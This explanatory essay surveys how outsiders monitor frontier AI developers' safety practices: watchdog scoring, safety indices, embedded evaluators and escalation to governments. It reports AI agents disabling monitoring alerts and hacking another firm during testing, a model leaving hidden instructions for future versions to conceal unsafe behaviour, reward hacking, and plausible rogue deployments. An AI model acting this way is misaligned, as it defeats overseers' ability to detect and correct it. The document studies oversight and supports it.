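# Independent monitoring of AI developers' safety practices and the escalation of concerns to governments

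## What it means to monitor an AI developer from outside

Independent monitoring of an AI developer means finding out, from a position the company does not control, whether it builds, tests and uses its AI systems safely. The companies monitored are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and a few others. A monitor can be a charity that reads what these companies publish, a research group that tests a model before release, an auditing firm or a public agency. Few monitors can order a company to do anything. If a monitor finds a serious problem and the company does not address it, the monitor can escalate, which means taking the concern to a body with power to act, usually a government.

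Frontier developers already test their own models, and they know those models better than anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for involving outsiders as well. People who work closely together tend to keep quiet about doubts that a stranger would voice. And a company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also earns money by releasing it, so its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. The paper cites tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes that found problems, which developers then fixed before release. The paper advocates a new auditing industry, and the developers had agreed to those tests. But the conflict of interest it describes is real even if everyone acts in good faith.

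### What there is to watch

The obvious thing to monitor is the model, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system can write, code and reason. Anyone with a subscription can test the public version. But a developer may have more capable models that it has not released, or offer selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time.

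A monitor may also examine the company's evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might measure whether a model could help somebody hack a company or build a bioweapon, or check whether it lies or does work that nobody assigned. The monitor needs to know the test conditions as well as the score. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make such results informative beyond the settings of the test. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

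Security covers two concerns: someone could steal or tamper with a model, and a model could escape the sealed environment where it is being tested.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, is harder to see from outside because it can happen before any release or without one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into another firm, Hugging Face, during a test. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted when he sued that OpenAI itself had reported in early October that agents at work inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Customers could not have noticed this by using ChatGPT.

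The last thing to monitor is the release decision, including who makes it, on what evidence, and whether the safety staff can stop a launch. To assess this, a monitor needs governance records and interviews more than technical tests. Brundage and colleagues warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an assessor examines one component and applies the conclusion to the whole organisation. For example, a monitor could test a released model thoroughly and find its safeguards sound without learning anything about a stronger model running inside the company.

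### Promises that outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about AI developers' safety practices comes from documents the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model. In a risk report, the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. System cards often give little detail about how the developer reached its results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

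Outside monitors can check a developer's promise more easily when its wording is specific. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days for an evaluation. SecureBio later disclosed that it got four, which anyone can compare with the five promised. Six technology companies made a less specific pledge in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values. As NPR describes it, the accord doesn't specify whose values count or how large a departure would matter, so it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken this pledge.

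A promise can be easy to check and still be too weak. Several evaluation groups have adopted a standard, cited in SecureBio's disclosure, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise exactly, SecureBio would have had only a quarter of that time.

Many promises fall in between. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He didn't define the term, but people know roughly what an employee can see. OpenAI published its terms in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the outside assessors could read the company's internal messaging system. Von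 Arx also noted that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

There is a case for tolerating vague commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) conceded that companies' "if-then" commitments, which say what they will do if a model shows some dangerous ability, were often relatively vague and thinly justified. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves with use. In his view, critics do better to watch how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually settles them, than to attack the lack of rigour. That seems fair for a young field, but it makes monitoring harder, because a company that may revise its framework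 at any time may also delete a promise it is about to break.

### From observation to escalation

Monitoring, when carried through to the end, has four steps: observing, gathering evidence, warning and escalating. Suppose a system card reports a reassuring result on a dangerous-biology test but does not explain how the developer ran it. The monitor notices the gap, then gathers evidence by asking for the records, talking to the testers and, if possible, running the test again. The monitor next warns the company, and perhaps later the public. If the warning has no effect, the monitor escalates to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature.

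People often confuse the terms used for the evidence step. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. "Evaluation", in their broad sense, means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims. The frontier audits they propose would combine verification and evaluation, measure the company against stated standards and draw on non-public information. They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to trust what the company says.

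The success of outside monitoring depends on access (what the monitor gets to see), credibility and influence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote in October 2026 that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's November terms, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, include checkpoints (saved copies of a model from points in its training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, selected according to what each evaluation needs. That is much more than the public gets, but basing the selection on need leaves room for argument over who decides what is needed.

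Monitoring is credible if other people have reason to believe its findings. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, spending six days on site in all. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) criticises the investigation for this. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the facts come from the investigators' own report. Their candour arguably helps, because a reader who knows which parts rest on AI analysis can give those parts less weight.

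A monitor has influence if its warnings change what anyone does, but evaluators start from a weak position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

A monitor can lose some credibility by gaining access, because access comes with conditions. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, is one of OpenAI's new assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell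 readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A charity that works from public documents doesn't have to accept such terms, but it sees much less.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) responded to the complaint that Congress neglected this work by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agencies' work on its own initiative to look for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that holds few inspections may still be in control, and that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because the people who complain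 do the work of looking for violations, and because a violation of an ambiguous law may be hard to recognise until someone objects to it.

The argument appeals to a government that lacks the staff to inspect AI companies. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) add that alarms can also deter, since an official who expects one may behave better. They also list ways alarms go wrong, most of which apply to monitoring AI developers too.

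The people who raise the alarm, called sentinels, can be biased. Students complain about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one. Similarly, customers have reason to complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but not when it gives them dangerous help they wanted. Customer complaints would therefore push a developer towards looser safeguards.

Sentinels can also lose credibility by raising alarms too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts in which the Supreme Court learns to ignore a judge who dissents too readily. Their most demanding condition is that an alarm be easy to verify. In their analysis of elections, a challenger's alarm can be highly informative, but only if voters can verify it with almost no effort. Otherwise, the incumbent calls it fake and many people disregard it. Claims about an unreleased model are close to the worst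 case, because the company holds the evidence needed to check them.

There may also be nobody close enough to notice a problem. Seifter (2018), a legal scholar, found that US state agencies are less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the shrinking state-level press follow them less closely. A lack of reported problems at a state agency is therefore weak evidence that it behaves well. Even fewer people can observe an AI model that a company uses internally, and most of them are the company's own staff.

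Patrols avoid several of these difficulties because inspectors do not wait for a victim to complain. But inspectors need the right to enter. Congress has formal powers over the agencies it funds, whereas a nonprofit evaluator enters an AI company by invitation and on terms the company has agreed to, so the company helps decide what the evaluator inspects.

### From verifiable claims to the Seoul commitments

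The idea that AI developers should make their conduct checkable is fairly recent. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) when many technology companies were adopting ethics principles. They observed that such principles were not binding and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. They proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and arguments, a deliberately looser standard than mathematical proof.

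They recommended ten mechanisms to support such claims. Four concerned institutions: outside auditing, red-team exercises (testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents. The other six concerned software and hardware, and included records that would let an investigator trace the cause of an accident, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding for academics to check industry's results. Several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI. They also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

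Governments then began to secure voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, committed to the White House that they would take measures including testing by outside experts before release. Researchers have since scored how well the companies complied. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that signatories pledged to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluation of their models. Under both sets of commitments, the companies still decided which outsiders to give access.

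Demand for outside monitoring rose sharply in the second half of 2026. The Hugging Face attack had shown that a developer's own test could harm someone outside the company. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea. The White House accord came at the end of that month. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) attributed the evaluators' new importance to the absence of any federal push for regulation. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Bonta filed his suit the same day. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents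 in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major lab has identified. If the numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of, and outsiders could not have learned this from the public record.

### Five views and four questions

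Supporters of monitoring AI developers disagree about who should do it. Some would rely on public watchdogs, who work from published evidence and don't need a company's permission. Others want evaluators inside the companies, where they can see unreleased models and talk to the staff who train them. Advocates of auditing want a regulated profession modeled on financial auditing, with common standards and rules on independence. Others think the state has to do it, since only a government can compel a company to open its records. Some would rely on employees, whom they expect to usually learn of problems first, and would focus on protecting those who speak up.

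Much of the disagreement concerns four questions. The first is what an outsider can verify. Someone who thinks published documents reveal a good deal has little reason to accept a company's conditions for access. The second is whether depending on the company for money or access biases what monitors report, which matters most for embedded evaluators and for auditors paid by the companies they audit. The third is when to take a concern to a government, since early reports may rest on thin evidence, but waiting for more may mean reporting after the harm has occurred. The fourth is whether warnings change what governments and companies do.

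## The case for watchdogs that work from public evidence

Supporters of public watchdogs rest much of their case on independence from the companies being monitored. A group that works from what AI developers publish needs no invitation, contract or early access to a model, so a company has nothing to withdraw. Unlike Apollo Research in its work with OpenAI, a watchdog hasn't agreed to any terms on what it may publish, and it can release findings the day it makes them.

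A watchdog that works from public evidence can compare companies by name, including those that refuse to cooperate. Evaluators who work by invitation learn only about the companies that invite them, which are unlikely to be the most careless. A watchdog that keeps old copies of a company's policies can also show that the company has removed a promise, which the company has little reason to point out. Anyone who doubts the finding can read the same documents.

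The Midas Project, a nonprofit, is one of several groups that do this work. It tracks individual promises by AI companies and announces when it thinks a company has broken one. It rated how well companies had kept their Seoul commitments and concluded that they fell short. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with policies that addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models, according to the announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

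AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored developers on what they were doing to avert catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates the site's last update to 15 September 2025, so it is best read as an archive. It was one person's project, and its lapse suggests a practical weakness of this approach, which is that a watchdog that takes nothing from the companies can be so small that its monitoring stops when one person runs out of time.

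SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies about twice a year. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their main models.

### From a promise to a score

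Watchdogs start by collecting developers' promises, which may appear in a safety framework, a blog post or an agreement with a government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began with a three-page document containing the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024.

The next job is to keep copies of companies' web pages, because companies can edit them without telling anyone. Open Terms Archive has recorded 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Comparing two successive copies shows which words changed and dates the edit to within about half a day. Software can record and compare the copies, but a person still has to decide whether an edit fixed a typing error or removed a safeguard.

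Most promises are too vague to score as written, so watchdogs break them into narrower questions. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which took considerable judgement. For example, the seventh commitment says, among other things, that companies will empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Because "empower" could mean almost anything, the researchers required that the company identify such a team and that its documents indicate it gave the team adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both.

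They then looked for evidence in each company's blog posts, research papers, system cards and policies, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. Two of them independently scored every company, recording a source and a quotation for each score. Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, got the point because their documents described safety assessments before a launch and teams with authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, got zero. The point is worth 3.3 percentage points of the total score. OpenAI may well have had a capable trust and safety team, but the researchers found no public document that met their test.

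A precise promise is easier to score, but people may still disagree about its purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave its nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. A yes-or-no indicator would record the promise as kept. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company against the agreement, accepts that OpenAI kept the promise but argues that it missed the intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

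Before scoring a company, a watchdog may ask for its side, as the Future of Life Institute does with a survey. In 2025 the institute asked whether independent organisations had tested a company's model for dangerous abilities before release. xAI, Elon Musk's company, answered no. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, answered yes but preferred not to name the testers. OpenAI named several, including METR and the American and British government institutes. It also acknowledged that it has the final say over what its system cards include from outside testers' reports. Replies like this can reveal facts that no published document contains. Zhipu's answer is much less useful because nobody outside the company can check it.

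Scoring takes judgment, even with yes-or-no questions. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team resolved the rest through discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, because when about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. They also published every score with its reason and sources, so a company can point to the exact scores it thinks are unfair.

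### What a missing document counts for

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum's members may take safety more seriously, but they also publish a great deal about their models, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using only public documents.

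Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 barely develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. Others may have had good security but received no credit because they kept the details private to avoid helping attackers.

That rule affects the ranking. Microsoft got 22 of the 30 points and Meta got 20. On the three indicators for weight security, Microsoft got two points and Meta got none. If the researchers had treated silence about security as unknown and left those indicators out, Microsoft and Meta would have tied with 20 points out of 27.

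The opposite problem arose with watermarking, the practice of marking AI-generated pictures and sound so that people can recognise them. Four indicators covered it, and companies that made no audio or visual models, including Anthropic, automatically received all four points. If inapplicable indicators had earned no points, Anthropic would have dropped from 80% to about 67%, and from second place to a tie for fourth with Amazon and Meta. If the four indicators had been left out of the scoring, it would have stayed second. None of these rules is obviously wrong, but a reader who sees only the final ranking wouldn't know that the scoring involved a choice between them.

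Weighting also affects the scores, even though the study counts every indicator equally, because a commitment split into more indicators counts for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so a company can get more than twice as many points for describing its models as for securing their weights.

### Grades for nine companies

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index relies on experts' judgement, whereas the White House study used fixed questions. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise, and each reviewer decided how much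 weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
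| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

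The plain average of six domains is a choice too. Meta's overall score is half as high again as Z.ai's, yet a reader who cared only about current harms would put both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta. (The hundredth of a point between the two Chinese companies means nothing.)

The reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. Either reading is defensible, since there are no public policies or complaints to judge them by.

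The reviewers' own views may also have affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. Those worries could well lower every grade, particularly for existential safety, the domain about keeping control of very powerful future systems, but it is less clear why they would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter noted that SaferAI's 2025 ratings also had Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The two rankings are not fully independent, though, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's evidence.

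### The record of withdrawn pledges

The index's most important finding, which depends less on anyone's grading, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause pledges by June 2026. Each had made some version of a pledge to pause if its models approached a specified level of danger, whatever its competitors did. One reviewer described Anthropic's new position as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Another noted that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival behaves differently. The reviewers said Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

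The promises in the current frameworks are conditional, and a reader has to check the earlier versions to see that the conditions are new. Someone who read only the current frameworks might think the promises reasonable.

Karnofsky defends vague early frameworks by arguing that companies should revise them as they learn, and this covers some of these changes. The same index credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework. But it is hard to see what four companies could have learned about safety that would make each loosen the same pledge. A simpler explanation is that they feared losing ground to one another, and the references to competitors in the new wording support it.

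A watchdog can also notice when a company may not be keeping a promise that is still in force. In September 2026, the Midas Project, which had already complained about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the same story, OpenAI had published a framework in May under which every new model would receive a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project looked for those levels in the documents for three releases between June and September and found none.

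OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the May document explains how its practices align with regulation. The Midas Project answered that the older policy has no separate assessment for loss of control. If that is right, using the older policy leaves out the category that matters most after the Hugging Face attack. The group could show that the levels were missing from the published documents, but it could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned levels and kept them private. The dispute matters legally because, since the start of 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

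### Do the scores reward disclosure or safety?

Critics object that monitoring based on public evidence measures how well a company documents its safety work, which may have little to do with how safe the company is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the index's grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The objection is strongest against reading the Transparency Index as a safety ranking. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's scoring sheets, gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects its training data from the web and explaining how a website can block it. OpenAI gets zero for not disclosing the size of its training data. Another indicator covers the pay and protections of the people who prepare the data. A developer can get that point by disclosing that it does not know.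 This rule is sensible for measuring openness but bad for measuring conduct, because that developer would outscore one that treats those workers well and says nothing about it.

The index is meant to measure transparency, not conduct. As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) explains, a secretive company can produce a good model, and an open company can produce a bad one. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added indicators and companies in between, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. IBM scored 95, while OpenAI finished in the middle of the field. In the White House study, OpenAI had come first and IBM had scored 53.3%. The two studies covered different questions and different years, so their rankings aren't comparable.

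The July index is open to the same criticism, though it sets out to judge safety. Its reviewers put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its evaluations. The Hugging Face attack came only weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence. Reviewers could see from the published record that OpenAI tested for many dangers, but they had little basis for judging whether it could contain the tests. A C+ is faint praise, however, and the same report criticised OpenAI because outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute also admits that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

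Watchdogs can reasonably place the burden of proof on companies, which made their promises in public and get credit for them in public. Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could publish more without revealing anything sensitive, and note that at least one had done so for each of the three indicators on weight security. If scorers gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, companies would do best by staying silent, and those with the most to hide would gain the most. Scorers are therefore justified in giving an undocumented practice a zero, but the zero is not evidence that the practice is missing.

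Good paperwork also can't improve a company's score on part of the July index. The domain on current harms covers reported incidents and standard safety tests of released models. xAI failed it, regardless of the company's framework, after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

Other monitors test how models behave instead of reviewing company policies. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker that runs models through 17 benchmarks. It says it pays for the evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it has also developed tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first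 seven places, which fits their position at the top of the July index. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes more often than xAI's Grok 4.7, at 62.8% against 50.9%, although Google has a much better grade than xAI. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, two newer Google models did best. If results differ this much between tests and between models from the same company, a single company grade is of little use in predicting how any one of its models will behave.

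The tracker is also relevant to a complaint from Mistral, a French developer that publishes its model weights for anyone to download and modify. Mistral told Axios that the July index penalises this approach, because its customers decide how to deploy a model and can add the controls they need. The complaint has some merit, since a framework written for a company that runs its own models may suit Mistral poorly. But Gray Swan found that models with public weights were generally easier to manipulate, and prompt injection succeeded against one such model, from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that businesses hosting such a model want it to behave reasonably by default. Anyone can test whether it does, because the weights are public.

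## The case for placing evaluators inside the companies

The Midas Project couldn't tell whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk levels in private. Someone working inside the company could have asked to see them. Supporters of embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work temporarily inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff) think that for many of the most important questions, the company similarly has the facts that would settle them but doesn't publish them, sometimes for good reasons.

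METR and Apollo Research support placing evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI publicly adopted this position in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them. Some of it would help malicious users, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to a few outsiders, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share. This is the company's account of its own motives, but the difficulty is real. For example, the White House study gave no credit for security measures that companies keep private, which an embedded evaluator could examine.

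### What testing a finished model leaves out

METR published its first evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and outsiders have tested many models since, usually around the time of release. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. If the developer has used the model internally before a test at launch, it has already taken that risk.

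Training can also remove the evidence a tester needs. Suppose a developer catches a model lying in tests and trains it until the lying stops. The training may have removed the tendency to lie, or it may have taught the model to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. Both outcomes look the same to a tester who has only the finished model. Checkpoints from before and after the training, along with a record of what it rewarded, give the tester some chance of telling which happened.

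METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the public needs more evidence about this problem, among others. METR also wants to know whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress. Nobody can answer these questions by using the public product.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders would have struggled to discover it, and they can't tell whether OpenAI has similar findings that it did not publish. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its work on models that covertly pursue their own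 aims, includes an article titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments".

Evaluators can use documents to answer the questions they think to ask, but they also want to talk to staff, who may mention something they had never considered. Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Earlier arrangements gave outsiders some of this information on narrower terms. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, assessing the company's arguments and evidence, and found its redactions justified on balance. Such a review starts from the case the company has chosen to make. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol,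 including its unedited chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post.

### One report on four companies

METR (2025) proposed to assess each developer periodically as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Its first attempt, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

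Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. An evaluator who reads these can sometimes see that an agent cheated on a task even though its finished work looks fine. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI in their own work and how fast their models were improving. Some told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

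METR combined this material with public sources and its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to mimic sunlight. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt any, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

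METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date and could comment, but they had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response. It says the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

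METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not the means to make it highly robust.

No public watchdog could have reached that conclusion, since it rests on tests of unreleased models and on what companies reported privately. METR says that its depth of access also let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The progress report is partly addressed to METR's supporters, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, but the claim is plausible because an evaluator who has seen only one released model can't say much about the most dangerous system a company is running.

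The public learns less from the report than METR did. METR concedes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn something about the four companies as a group but little about which has the worst problem. The Future of Life Institute's index, by contrast, names and ranks companies, but the institute has to accept their official reports without verification.

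The report also became outdated quickly. METR published it in May, about two months after the assessment period ended, and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in 2026, but even two assessments a year would leave long gaps when models change this fast, which is a good argument for keeping evaluators inside the companies.

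### From a three-week pilot to a public pledge

By March 2026, a METR staff member had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. OpenAI ran a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's internal agents. This exercise was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

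*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes the conditions of the review. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected the safeguards in use, but the two groups of evaluators had not verified the fixes.

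OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future. The pilot suggests that a developer can learn a good deal from two outsiders in three weeks, but the public, which had only the summary, learned much less.

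Amodei made his pledge on 12 September, in an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He presented embedded evaluators as the first step of that plan, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The evaluators were to be independent and to have employee-level access. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would make the same arrangement. Employee-level access matters because employees can look into something that seems odd without first explaining why they need to see it, which visitors can rarely do.

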